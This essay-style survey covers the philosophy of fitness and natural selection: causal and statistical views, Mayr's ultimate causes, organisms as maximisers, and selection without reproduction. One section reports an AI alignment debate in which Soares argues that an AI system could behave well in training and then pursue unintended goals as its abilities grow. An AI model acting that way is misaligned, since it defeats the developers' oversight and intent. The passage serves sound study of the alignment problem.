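Other philosophers think that selection is a causal process. Roberta Millstein defines it as a sampling process in which physical differences between organisms help to cause differences in their reproduction. She leaves out the word "fitness" to avoid the argument over its definition. Pence and Ramsey object that she still needs the concept. If hair affects survival in some mammal, so does the exact pattern of each animal's hairs, but selection does not act on every difference in pattern. To decide which differences matter, and how much, biologists would need some measure of how a trait contributes to reproduction, which Pence and Ramsey regard as a measure of fitness.

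Sober has since taken a position between the two camps. In *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, he grants that a trait's fitness does not represent a causal power of the trait to promote survival and reproduction, but argues that *variation* in fitness across a population does cause the proportions of traits to change. For instance, if an experimenter mixed fast- and slow-growing bacteria in one flask and put only fast-growing ones in another, the proportions would shift in the first flask but not the second. Bourrat (2015), in *Reconceptualising Evolution by Natural Selection*, also calls selection a causal process, but one that results from differences between individuals.

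The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Matthen and Ariew accept that predictive fitness may count as a cause in the sense that it raises the probability of an outcome, but they deny that it is a cause in the way that a physical process such as a collision is. Whether fitness is a cause therefore depends largely on what the word "cause" requires. Variation in fitness qualifies if it is enough that changing one thing would reliably change another, as in the two flasks, but not if a cause must have some effect of its own beyond the births and deaths that make up the total. The first standard seems more reasonable for biology, since under the second it would also be wrong to say that heat boils water.

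### Telling selection from drift

Suppose biologists estimate that two types should leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the next generation the ratio is 5 to 5. The difference could be due to chance, or the estimate could be wrong. If there are ten offspring, each with a 70% chance of belonging to the first type, an even split will happen about one time in ten. Earlier counts may not settle the matter, because chance could have produced the 7 to 3 ratio too, and the same doubt applies to the counts before those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists need a way to recognise fitness without counting offspring.

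Frédéric Bouchard and Alexander Rosenberg therefore defend *ecological fitness*, a relation between an organism's traits and its surroundings. They adapt a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which one organism is fitter than another if its traits better solve the environment's "design problems". A biologist might see that one moth is better camouflaged on the local tree bark than another and judge it fitter before either has bred. On this view, offspring numbers are fallible evidence of fitness.

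This avoids circularity only if biologists can say what the design problems are. There may be no limit to their number, and nobody has a general method for measuring how well an organism solves them all. If a "design problem" is just anything that stops an organism from leaving descendants, the account is circular again. Bouchard responds by making persistence the overarching problem, while the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed control of energy.

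Biologists can often detect selection without studying any traits, although drift can make counts from one small population misleading. They can set up ten identical populations, each with equal numbers of the two types. If chance alone decided which type took over, there would be a 1 in 512 chance of the same type winning in all ten. Such a result would be good evidence of selection even if nobody knew why that type won. To find out why, biologists would have to examine the organisms and their surroundings.

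Knowing the causes also distinguishes Brandon's two patches of plants, where similar seed counts come from faster growth in one patch and soil full of lead in the other. Pence and Ramsey worry that statisticalists, who define selection and drift by their outcomes, will blur such distinctions. Matthen and Ariew can accept that lead killed some of the seedlings, but they deny that one can generally work out from a population's history what share of the change was due to selection and what share to chance, any more than one can for four tosses of a coin. Their view is compatible with ordinary experiments, which compare the chances of different outcomes.

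### What the driver would be

If fitness is only a record, reproduction cannot be a force that drives evolution. The causes are the traits and surroundings that lead some organisms to leave more offspring than others. In Darwin's example, these include the wolves' legs and the speed of their prey. The number of pups is a result, which biologists use to measure the advantage.

If Sober is right that variation in fitness is itself a cause of evolution, reproduction plays a larger part, but its effect depends on the relative difference in offspring between variants, not on the total number. If every organism left twice as many offspring, a variant with 22 offspring to its rivals' 20 would spread no faster per generation than it did with 11 to their 10. If every organism left the same number, selection would stop, however high that number was.

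In the ecological view, the match between traits and environment drives evolution, and that match can change while reproduction stays the same. If only slow prey remained, long legs might no longer be worth the food needed to grow them, and short-legged wolves could begin to spread without any change in how wolves breed.

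## Do organisms, or evolution itself, aim at reproduction?

Even if fitness is only a record of births and deaths, organisms might still have evolved to pursue it. Biologists can seem to suggest this when they call reproductive success the "ultimate" explanation of an animal's behaviour. The zoologist Ernst Mayr, who did much to popularise the term, used it for causes in the past, not for purposes.

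### What "ultimate" means

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter. Unlike a screech owl nesting beside it, it has inherited a genetic make-up that responds to certain signals from the environment. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to leave, and cold air had arrived that day on northerly winds. Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, because they act on the individual bird. He called the winter shortage of insects and the genetic make-up ultimate causes, because they go back through thousands of generations of selection.

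Biologists can disagree needlessly when they confuse the two kinds of cause. Mayr quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who argued against the view that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb's evidence was that even the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land, will grow legs if fed thyroid gland. The gland explains how a particular tadpole grows legs, but selection may still explain why tadpoles respond to it that way.

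According to Mayr, evolutionary biologists who ask "why?" mean "how come?", not "what for?". A warbler migrates partly because earlier warblers that left in time survived to breed, whether or not it anticipates winter. Mayr did think that individuals can act purposefully, because they run on a program, as a computer does. His examples include birds that migrate and males that display to females. But he wrote that natural selection is "definitely not" purposive, since a historical process has no program to follow. Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, reads Mayr as denying real purposes even to organisms, which seems to go further than Mayr's article does.

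Many later biologists took "ultimate" to mean "what for?" According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig thinks they have merged two distinctions, between immediate and historical causes and between a trait's mechanism and its function. A trait that spread by chance has a history but may have no function. *More on how and why*, a reply by biologists who want to drop Mayr's terms, points out that even two commentaries defending "ultimate causation" disagree about whether such a trait has an ultimate cause.

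Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, reports that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary explanations" instead. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen had already divided the subject more finely in 1963, into four questions that don't concern what the animal wants: how a trait works, how it develops during a lifetime, what its evolutionary history is, and what it contributes to survival and reproduction.

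### Adaptations in place of a goal

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides concluded that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes their reasoning that selection cannot tailor an organism's behaviour to a particular situation. Selection only makes some inherited mechanisms more common than others, depending on how well they worked for earlier generations.

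The taste for sugar, for example, helped people survive when calories were scarce and sweetness was a good sign of nourishing food. It persists where sweets are cheap and overeating is the greater danger. If taste buds tracked fitness itself, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

Contraception is a similar case. Sexual desire often led to offspring, so selection could favour it even in animals that don't know sex causes pregnancy. Couples who use contraception still have the desire but deliberately prevent the result that made selection favour it. A person whose only goal was inclusive fitness would use contraception only when having a child now would mean fewer surviving descendants or relatives later.

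An animal would also find it hard to act on a desire for fitness. It would have to predict how each meal or fight would affect the number of its grandchildren, and it would learn whether it was right only years later, if ever. An animal that acts on hunger gets feedback much sooner, because the hunger goes away within minutes of eating.

One objection is that a chess program also only executes instructions, yet people reasonably say that it is trying to win. A good chess program still picks moves that tend to win in a new position, because its instructions rank positions by the chance of winning. An animal with fitness as its goal should likewise change its behaviour when a familiar cue stops predicting offspring. The human tastes for sugar and sex mostly don't change in this way.

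For the same reason, present-day birth counts are poor evidence about which traits are adaptations. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that studying whether people's current behaviour increases their fitness neither tests hypotheses about the design of the mind nor suggests new ones. A desire for status, for example, could still be an adaptation even if rich men today had no more children than poor men, because it might have led to more children in the past.

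### Does selection maximise anything?

Selection might push a population towards the maximum of some quantity, or it might produce individuals that behave as if they were maximising something. Paternotte (2020) separates these two ideas in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*.

A population's average fitness can fall under selection, even though Fisher's fundamental theorem seems to show that selection maximises it. This can happen because an individual's fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is like.

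Suppose that the members of a large asexual population meet in random pairs. Without any help, each would leave 0.9 surviving offspring. A helper gives its partner one extra offspring, at a cost of half an offspring to itself, and the others give nothing. If p is the share of helpers, then helpers leave 0.4 + p offspring on average and non-helpers leave 0.9 + p. Non-helpers always do better by half an offspring, so they spread:

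| Generation | Share of helpers | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.01 | 1.51 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The population starts out growing by 35% a generation and ends up shrinking by 10%, although selection favours the fitter type throughout. Over the first generation, average fitness falls from 1.35 to 1.333. The increase in non-helpers, who leave more offspring, would raise it by 0.017 if nothing else changed, but everyone now meets fewer helpers, which lowers it by 0.033. On the modern reading that Paternotte describes, Fisher's theorem covers only the gain of 0.017. It gives the change that selection would produce in a constant environment, and the environment includes the other members of the population.

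Inheritance can also hold average fitness below its maximum. Suppose individuals with two different versions of a gene have a fitness of 1, and those with two copies of the same version have a fitness of 0.8. Even if everyone started with two different versions, half of their offspring would inherit two matching copies, and average fitness would drop to 0.9 and stay there.

In other cases selection is cyclical. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill rivals that make neither. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, and toxin-makers can invade again. Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson, whom Woodford quotes, cite such cycles and chaotic changes as a reason to deny that evolution generally maximises inclusive fitness "or any other quantity".

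### Organisms as if they had a goal

Selection could still produce individuals that act like maximisers, even if the population as a whole does worse. The non-helpers in the table behave exactly like players who care only about how many offspring they have. The biologist Alan Grafen has long argued that organisms resemble rational agents whose goal is inclusive fitness, rather than long life, happiness or intelligence. His mathematical argument assumes that individuals' effects on one another's fitness simply add up. Using a similar approach, Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset found that many quantities could serve as the goal.

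In 2016, Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens proposed testing such claims by comparing when selection would spread a trait with when a rational player with a certain goal would choose it. With the costs and benefits in the table, helping spreads under Hamilton's rule if relatedness is above 1/2. A player who wants to maximise inclusive fitness adds its own gain to its partner's gain multiplied by relatedness. If the partner helps and relatedness is 3/4, this player scores 0.875 by helping and 0.625 by not helping. At 1/4 the scores are reversed, and at 1/2 they are equal. Selection therefore favours helping in exactly the conditions in which this player would help.

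The match can fail when the effects are not additive. Paternotte's example is a coordination game, which could describe two animals choosing where to feed. Each scores 2 if both go to a rich site, 1 if both go to a poor one, and 0 if they split up. Among unrelated animals, a type that always goes to the rich site spreads once it makes up more than 1/3 of the population. If partners have a relatedness of 1/4, the threshold falls to 2/9, because relatives are more likely to be of the same type and so to choose the same site. But a player trying to maximize inclusive fitness would still use the threshold of 1/3. Partners always get equal scores, so adding a share of the partner's score multiplies every outcome by the same amount and leaves the threshold unchanged.

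A goal that Grafen described in 1979 does give the right threshold. It is a weighted average of the player's actual score and the score the player would have had if its partner had made the same choice as the player, with relatedness as the weight on the second score. Paternotte proves that this goal matches selection in every game with two players and two options.

No one has found a goal that works in all games. Paternotte argues that Grafen's goal fails in a game with three types, because relatedness affects the evolutionary stability of the most cooperative type but not its appeal to a rational player. The paper's own formulas weaken this example, because they show that the most cooperative type can always resist the others once it is common. In them, relatedness affects only how common that type must become before it starts to spread.

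Another approach uses a general form of Hamilton's rule that holds even when fitness effects are not additive. Its costs and benefits are statistical relationships across the whole population, so Okasha objects that an individual does not control them and cannot be said to aim at them. Paternotte replies that relatedness is also a population statistic, yet most theorists accept it as part of an individual's goal in the simple, additive case. The models also deal with simple traits that depend on a single gene, while organisms look designed mainly because many complex traits fit together.

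In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits have unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. A gene can break this unity if it gets into more than its fair share of a plant's pollen but makes the plant less fertile, because the gene and the rest of the plant then serve no single goal. Where unity does hold, treating the organism as having a goal helps to predict and explain its traits. This does not imply that the organism has any idea of offspring, and a bacterium could pass Okasha and Martens's test.

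### Purposes without reproduction

The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot explain purposes in biology by how a living thing keeps itself going, not by how it evolved. On their view, an animal's chewing and swallowing count as eating only because they are part of a longer process that nourishes it. Warblers migrate to where the insects are, and someone who knows how warblers live can tell that something has gone wrong with one that stays behind and starves, without counting its offspring or knowing about its ancestors.

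Foot adds that a purpose of this kind need not be anyone's aim. Plants grow upwards to reach the light, but she thinks it fanciful to say that her honeysuckle is trying to reach it.

Woodford uses this account to argue that reproduction is one of the things organisms do, not the purpose of everything else they do. For example, warblers migrate to find insects, and that explanation is complete without mentioning reproduction. A defender of the Darwinian view will reply that selection for reproduction shaped the whole life cycle, including migration. Woodford accepts this history but denies that it shows what migration is for in a warbler's life. After all, animals that never breed still eat, heal and avoid predators.

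This works well for activities that keep an animal alive, but less well for male *Antechinus*, whose hormones help them compete for mates and then destroy their bodies. Thompson and Foot can say that the hormones serve reproduction, since their account includes reproduction among a species' normal activities. But then reproduction sometimes takes priority over everything else an animal does, and only evolutionary history seems able to explain why this happens in these males and not in most other mammals.

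### The dispute over humans and genetic fitness

AI researchers treat contraception as possible evidence about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but that humans do not pursue it. Their ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Once humans could reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness. Soares fears that an AI system could similarly behave well in training but turn out to pursue something else as its abilities grew. TekhneMakre and Cannell (2023) quote and debate this argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*

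Soares also asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that uses calculation to find safe places with plenty of food, and finds them better than the enjoyment does. The offer includes compensation for any loss of attractiveness to mates. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse.

Kaj Sotala replies that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the target of selection. He imagines a breeder who has 100 moths and prefers pale ones. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two copies of the gene version for pale colour breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one copy and 8 of the 16 with none. That version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%, so it has the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. The calculation would be the same if birds had eaten the moths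 the breeder rejected. Sotala adds that the favoured trait keeps changing, as when soot made dark moths harder for birds to see and cleaner air later gave pale ones the advantage.

Critics of Sotala reply that changes in the wild are not arbitrary. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe what stayed the same better than any colour does. This part of the dispute is mostly about wording, since both sides expect the same moths to spread. The word "target" fits the breeder's preference for pale moths, but there is no such preference for a colour when birds do the selecting.

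Sotala also makes the factual claim that people still pursue the things selection favoured in their ancestors. These include sex and children, among many other things, and people limited family size long before modern contraception. In the 1980s, Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, ended in infanticide. This is good evidence that children have always competed with other concerns, but it does not show that people pursue genetic fitness, because wanting children is not the same as wanting copies of one's genes. Soares points out that parents would probably still love their children if the children somehow no longer had genomes.

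Jacob Cannell thinks Soares is judging by the wrong result. In Cannell (2023), *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he counts humanity as a great success for evolution because, by his estimate, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and there are none. He also argues that some people do pursue fitness, such as noble families who cared about their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm.

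TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer, objects that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. A gene can therefore spread while driving its species towards extinction, as the table shows for not helping. Cannell replies that selection also acts between larger groups and has produced defences against genes that spread while harming the body. How much selection between groups shaped human evolution is a factual question, but even if the answer favoured Cannell, the size of the human population would be weak evidence about what people want. Food and technology are useful for almost any goal, and they increase the population whether or not anyone intends this.

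Cannell adds that many individuals in every species fail to breed, so human childlessness is not unusual. TekhneMakre replies that it matters whether those individuals could have bred if they had tried. Few men want to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children choose to avoid pregnancy. These facts are better evidence of people's motives than the population count.

The writer tailcalled asks which organisms evolution favours, and finds that the answer depends on how one weights them. By number of individuals, the winner may be *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny marine bacterium with about 10^28 members. By mass it is trees, and by energy flow it is algae and grasses. Commenters suggested weighting by the energy a species controls, including fire and power stations, which would put humans first. The choice of measure is a matter of definition and does not affect Soares's argument,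 which requires only a process that selects for one thing and produces a mind that pursues another. Humans could be an example of this whether or not they had "won" at evolution.

During the debate TekhneMakre came to agree that humans are not "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution has no goals. TekhneMakre now uses the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects for one thing and creates an agent that tries to achieve something else. This change makes most of the argument about evolution's "utility function", or goal, unnecessary.

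The remaining question, raised in *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, is whether human drives will still lead to high fitness if the environment moves far enough from the one in which they evolved. This is largely a factual question, and the evidence so far is mixed. One commenter on Cannell's post gives the world fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, slightly more than the 2.1 or so needed to keep the population stable, but many rich countries are well below that level. If differences in the desire for children are partly heritable, selection should strengthen the desire over many generations. *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?* raises the possibility of selection eventually producing people who pursue only fitness. That would require conditions to stay stable for long enough, and culture and technology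 are changing much faster than genes.

The participants also disagree about how closely AI training resembles evolution. Sotala thinks developers have an advantage because they can keep selecting for the same thing, while selection pressures in nature keep changing. But consistent selection does not guarantee that a system learns the intended goal, since it may learn any drive that produces high scores during training. Sotala accepts that a drive can have very different effects in a new setting, and doubts only that human history shows the change is likely to be catastrophic. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison for another reason. Animals of most species cannot pass on what they learn, whereas humans can build on the knowledge of earlier generations. Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to this change, and argues that AI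 training has no similar barrier to remove.

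## Can natural selection work without reproduction?

Even if no organism aims at reproduction, natural selection might still be impossible without it. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, like most later definitions, compare parents with their offspring. But some living things seem to last because of their traits even though they leave few offspring or aren't the kind of thing that could have any.

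Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah, looks like a forest of separate trees. Its trunks are shoots from a single root system, which has spread over more than 100 acres and is probably between 9,000 and 16,000 years old. Aspens can reproduce by seed, but we would learn little about why Pando has done so well by counting its seedlings.

Clades are even harder to fit into a theory of natural selection that requires reproduction. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the mammals. One species of mammal can split into two, but the mammals as a whole can only gain species, lose them or die out. Yet clades differ in traits that affect how long they last. Neto and Doolittle (2022), in *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, cite a survey of about 30,000 living and 20,000 fossil genera of marine animals, which found that clades whose species lived in many different ways became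 rich in species because they survived extinctions better, especially mass extinctions.

Communities of several species raise another problem. A holobiont is an animal or plant together with its microbes. Many hosts pick up microbes from their surroundings, so a young host's microbes may come from many older hosts, and the new holobiont then has no single parent.

The extreme case is Gaia, James Lovelock's name for life on Earth together with the air, water and rock it interacts with. Lovelock and Lynn Margulis argued that this system tends to keep the planet fit for life. Dawkins objected that natural selection cannot have shaped Gaia, because there is only one and it has no daughter planets. Parts of the system have nonetheless lasted a very long time. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the example of the modern nitrogen cycle, which has run for about 2.7 billion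 years while the species that carry out its steps have changed.

### Energy and persistence

In the 1970s, Van Valen proposed measuring fitness by control of energy. Organisms use some of their energy to stay alive, and he thought selection increases the surplus, which they can put into growth or reproduction. By this measure, an aspen that uses its surplus to grow new trunks can be as fit as one that uses it to make seeds. Biologists can also use the measure to compare species whose offspring have little in common, such as herring and elephants.

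However, energy does not always predict which variants will spread. If a mutation made mice store twice as much fat but left them sterile, the mutation would increase their energy surplus and still disappear when they died.

Bouchard, drawing on Van Valen's work, argues that a lineage's evolutionary success is how long it lasts. Reproduction is one way for a lineage to last, and growth is another. A lineage can consist of a single organism, such as the aspen Pando. Pando grows into new ground before competitors can take it, and its roots carry nutrients to new shoots at the edges.

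Under this measure, fitness would have to be a lineage's chance of surviving for some future period, because all lineages alive today go back to the same distant ancestors and so have lasted equally long. The ranking of lineages could depend on the period chosen. A fast-breeding weed might have better prospects than an aspen grove over ten years but worse ones over ten thousand.

Bouchard also thinks that selection can act within Pando. Its trunks grow in different soils and differ slightly in their genes, so some parts of the grove spread while others wither. Papale accepts this but points out that the trunks are then reproducing. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about strawberries, which send out runners that become new plants. If the new plants vary and pass on their differences to the plants that grow from their own runners, selection can act on them. This seems right, so Pando is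 a poor example of selection without reproduction, though it does show that an organism can adapt without having offspring of its own.

### Survival alone

*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) describes how the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, an early critic of Gaia, has since tried to reconcile it with natural selection. He argues that selection can work through survival alone, among things that neither reproduce nor compete. If some last longer than others because of their traits, those traits will become more common among the survivors.

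Suppose there are 1,000 fragile things and 1,000 durable ones, and none of them reproduce. Each year, a fragile thing has a 90% chance of surviving and a durable one has a 99% chance. After 50 years, about 5 fragile things and 605 durable ones remain (1,000 × 0.90^50 and 1,000 × 0.99^50). The durable kind has risen from half of the total to 99%, as a fitter variant would in a reproducing population. But nothing new has arisen, and the total has shrunk from 2,000 to 610. After 700 years, fewer than one thing would be left on average.

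Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes between using natural selection to explain why some traits are more common than others and using it to help explain how new adaptations originate. Reproduction matters a great deal for the second. Suppose an improvement requires two mutations, each with a one-in-a-million chance per individual per year. An immortal individual with the first mutation would wait a million years, on average, for the second. If it had a million descendants with the first mutation, one of them would probably get the second within a year or two. Selection makes the combination much more likely to arise by making the first mutation common.

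In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population as a group of causally connected individuals that meet Lewontin's conditions by reproducing. Populations fit this definition to varying degrees. In a paradigm case, parents pass on traits reliably, small changes in traits usually make small differences to fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck or location. Such populations can produce eyes and wings. Marginal cases lack some of these features. In Brandon's patch of plants on soil full of lead, for example, location decided which plants did well. Godfrey-Smith considers it artificial to extend the theory to things that do not reproduce.

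Doolittle answers that survivors can change. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 planets with life, each has a 10% chance of losing it in each age of its history. A planet that keeps its life through an age has a 2% chance of acquiring a change in that age, such as a more reliable nutrient cycle, that cuts the risk to 1%. After 50 ages, about 102 planets still have life, and about 100 of those have the change, even though no planet started with it or copied it from another.

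Survival has therefore done more than sort what was already there, but this gets harder as the number of steps increases. At the same rate, ten further changes would take about 500 ages, and a planet with a 1% risk in each age has only a 0.7% chance of lasting that long. The odds improve if each change lowers the risk further. Doolittle also expects most of the changes to come from ordinary selection among the organisms on the planet. For example, bacteria exchange genes largely because selection favours viruses and other agents that move between cells. As a side effect, the exchange helps whole communities recover from disasters, so it may be more common on planets where life has lasted. Ordinary selection makes it much more plausible that adaptations could accumulate, but it depends on the organisms reproducing.

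### Reproduction as a product of selection

If survival alone can be a kind of selection, reproduction might itself have evolved by selection. *From Survivors to Replicators* (Bourrat, 2014) uses simple simulations to argue that it could. The simulated populations began with neither reproduction nor heredity, but selection still changed their make-up. When mutations could introduce new variation, both reproduction and heredity evolved.

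In the early steps Papale describes, a mutation first allows an individual to produce others, but they do not inherit the ability. The population still dwindles, because each producer eventually dies and no new producer replaces it. In the next step, the new individuals can produce others too, so the ability can spread.

An individual leaves far more descendants if its offspring inherit the ability to reproduce. Suppose an individual has a 90% chance of surviving each year and produces one offspring every five years on average. If its offspring survive and reproduce at the same rates, the expected population grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 a year and reaches about 117 after 50 years, including the original individual. If the offspring survive at the same rate but cannot reproduce, the expected population after 50 years is about 0.06.

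Bourrat's result is a good reason to leave reproduction out of the definition of selection. If selection required reproduction by definition, it could not help explain how reproduction began. The result also helps explain why reproduction is so widespread. Once individuals can pass on the ability to reproduce, populations whose members only survive cannot keep up unless those members hardly ever die, like the immortal plants on the full hillside.

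### Populations without parents

Bourrat still needed reproduction to keep a population from dying out. The philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau argued in 2014 that something else could do this. Reproduction makes new individuals and gives them traits like their parents', but a population might get both results without any parents.

In Charbonneau's thought experiment, a researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison, and counts the survivors of each type. The researcher then makes a new batch with the types in the same proportions as among the survivors, and repeats the procedure. If two types start out equally common and one survives twice as often as the other, the ratio will be 2 to 1 after one round and 1,024 to 1 after ten. The more resistant type takes over even though no bacterium descends from another.

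Papale builds on this to restate Lewontin's conditions. Selection in its minimal form requires only memory and variation that affects fitness. Papale defines memory as a correlation between successive states of the population, so memory is stronger when the mix of types changes less from one moment to the next. To produce adaptations, a population also needs regeneration, the ability to maintain or increase its size by making new members, however they are made. Parents that pass on traits to their offspring provide both memory and regeneration, but Papale holds that other processes can too.

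Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, accept that things that do not reproduce can undergo the weak kind of selection. But they reply that nobody has found a real case of such things undergoing the kind that builds complex adaptations. They argue that the researcher's bacteria do not settle the dispute, because the researcher does all the remembering and replacing. They compare the population to a swimmer whose every movement is made by people hidden underwater.

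The comparison is fair for judging what bacteria can do by themselves, but it does not refute Charbonneau's more general point. If the researcher's method sometimes introduced errors, and the researcher made the next batch by copying the errors that survived well, improvements could build up over many rounds. Selection needs some way of keeping what worked and making more of it, but it does not logically require a parent to do this.

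Natural examples are less convincing. Charbonneau suggests prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Cells make the original proteins, so one prion does not make another from its own material. Zhang and Li answer that giving its shape to the next prion is enough to make a prion a parent. Charbonneau also cites fish that release steroids into the water, where the steroids influence the sex of the next generation. The water seems to carry information about the whole population from one generation to the next. But a surplus of one sex leads to fewer of that sex in the next generation, so the steroids push the sex ratio the opposite way instead of preserving it. Every fish also has parents from which it inherited its sensitivity to the steroids.

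Holobionts are Papale's best candidate. In a model by the biologist Joan Roughgarden, young hosts take up microbes at random from a common pool, and the microbes multiply inside them. Hosts with more helpful microbes leave more offspring. The hosts and microbes then return to separate pools, from which the next generation of holobionts forms. Holobionts with many helpful microbes become more common, although no holobiont has a particular holobiont as its parent.

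Zhang and Li agree that this is regeneration without parents at the level of the holobiont, but they doubt that it can produce complex adaptations there. A mutation that kills the host does much less harm to its microbes, which can live without a host or move to another one, so the partners do not share the same fate. Mixing also breaks up combinations of host and microbe genes that work well together before selection can improve them. And the hosts and microbes in the model all reproduce, so reproduction still supplies the new members.

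Zhang and Li also object to Papale's definition of memory. Suppose that half of a population is black and half is white, and that each black individual leaves three black offspring while each white one leaves one white offspring. The next generation will be 75% black. This is clearly natural selection, but because the mix has changed so much, memory is weak on Papale's definition. Strong selection would then count against a population's ability to evolve by selection. The objection works against the definition as worded, but Papale could repair the definition by requiring only that each state carry forward the effects of earlier selection. The lack of natural examples is a more serious problem. Papale says that the burden of proof is on those who rule out selection without reproduction in advance, but a biologist can accept that it is possible and still see no reason to rewrite a theory that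 covers all the known cases.

### A clone in a chemostat

Neto and Doolittle try to answer the objection that persistence cannot build adaptations. They imagine a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh liquid flows while old liquid flows out, carrying some of the microbes with it. A single *E. coli* cell in a one-litre vessel multiplies into a billion, and the outflow then keeps the number steady. The cells have plenty of food and never exchange genes. At each round of division, on average, a quarter of the cells leave two descendants in the vessel, half leave one and a quarter leave none.

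Neto and Doolittle call any cell and all its descendants a subclone. A subclone can grow or shrink, but it has no offspring of its own. Eventually, all the cells in the vessel will descend from one of the original billion, and the subclones founded by the others will have died out. By luck alone, this would take billions of generations. If one cell acquired a 10% growth advantage per generation, its subclone could take over in about 435 generations, provided the outflow did not carry away the first few mutants.

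At the level of cells this is ordinary natural selection, but Neto and Doolittle argue that it is also selection for persistence among subclones. Subclones could last for reasons other than fast growth. Some might contain cells that cling to the walls and escape the outflow. Others might have a high mutation rate that occasionally rescues them, or members that supply one another with nutrients. Many different mutations could produce each of these traits, so one can explain why a subclone was likely to last without knowing which mutation it had. Neto and Doolittle compare this to explaining the First World War by Europe's alliances instead of by the aim of the assassin in Sarajevo.

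They also have an answer to the problem of shrinking numbers. Every living cell founds a new subclone, so there are always new candidates, and the clone can accumulate improvements. Similarly, a clade can become more varied and widespread as its species split, which makes it harder to wipe out.

However, the new candidates come from cell division. Neto and Doolittle accept that subclones could not persist unless cells reproduced, and claim only that higher-level explanations are useful in their own right. The chemostat therefore supports both Doolittle's view that something can accumulate adaptations without having offspring and Godfrey-Smith's view that adaptations can accumulate only if reproduction happens somewhere.

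It is also a thought experiment that nobody tested by experiment or simulation. Arthur and Wilkinson contrast it with an earlier computer model by Hywel Williams and Timothy Lenton, in which microbes in connected flasks evolve and start to recycle nutrients although no rule in the model requires it. For fast growth, the answer already follows from standard population genetics. It is much less obvious how often a slow-growing subclone would win by clinging to the walls or by cooperating, and a simulation could test this.

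### Selection for function

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues extended the idea of selection to non-living things such as minerals and stars. These consist of parts that can combine in many ways, and combinations that last longer tend to accumulate. Wong and colleagues called this "selection for function" and measure the result by functional information, which is higher when a smaller fraction of the possible arrangements can perform a function at least as well as a given one. If one arrangement in a million can, the functional information is log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

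Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, apply the idea to biology but make weaker claims for it. They leave out the mathematics of information and treat selection for function as a way of describing evolution rather than a new cause of it. Their examples include plants whose seeds sprout in different years, so one drought cannot kill them all. Ordinary selection explains this as bet-hedging, as it does for the perennial in unpredictable years. Selection for function focuses on the mixture of early and late seeds, which keeps the population going even though no plant has the whole mixture as a trait.

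In a case like this, where organisms reproduce and pass on their traits, the new description adds little to the explanation. It is more useful for the chemistry that came before life. Thomas and colleagues suggest that longer-lasting networks of reactions could have become more common before anything could copy itself, and provided a stable setting in which copying later began. They cite experiments in which chemical mixtures were repeatedly wetted and dried, and kept some of their patterns from one cycle to the next without replication. But they think it equally plausible that the first self-copying molecules were rare and unstable and outgrew everything else.

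Thomas and colleagues also set limits that bring their view close to Godfrey-Smith's. Lasting longer cannot lead to cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variants, for example by splitting existing systems or reassembling their parts. Several variants must also exist at the same time, so that some can outlast others. For this reason they exclude the biosphere, although a table in their paper lists Gaia among the systems the idea covers.

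### Simulated biospheres

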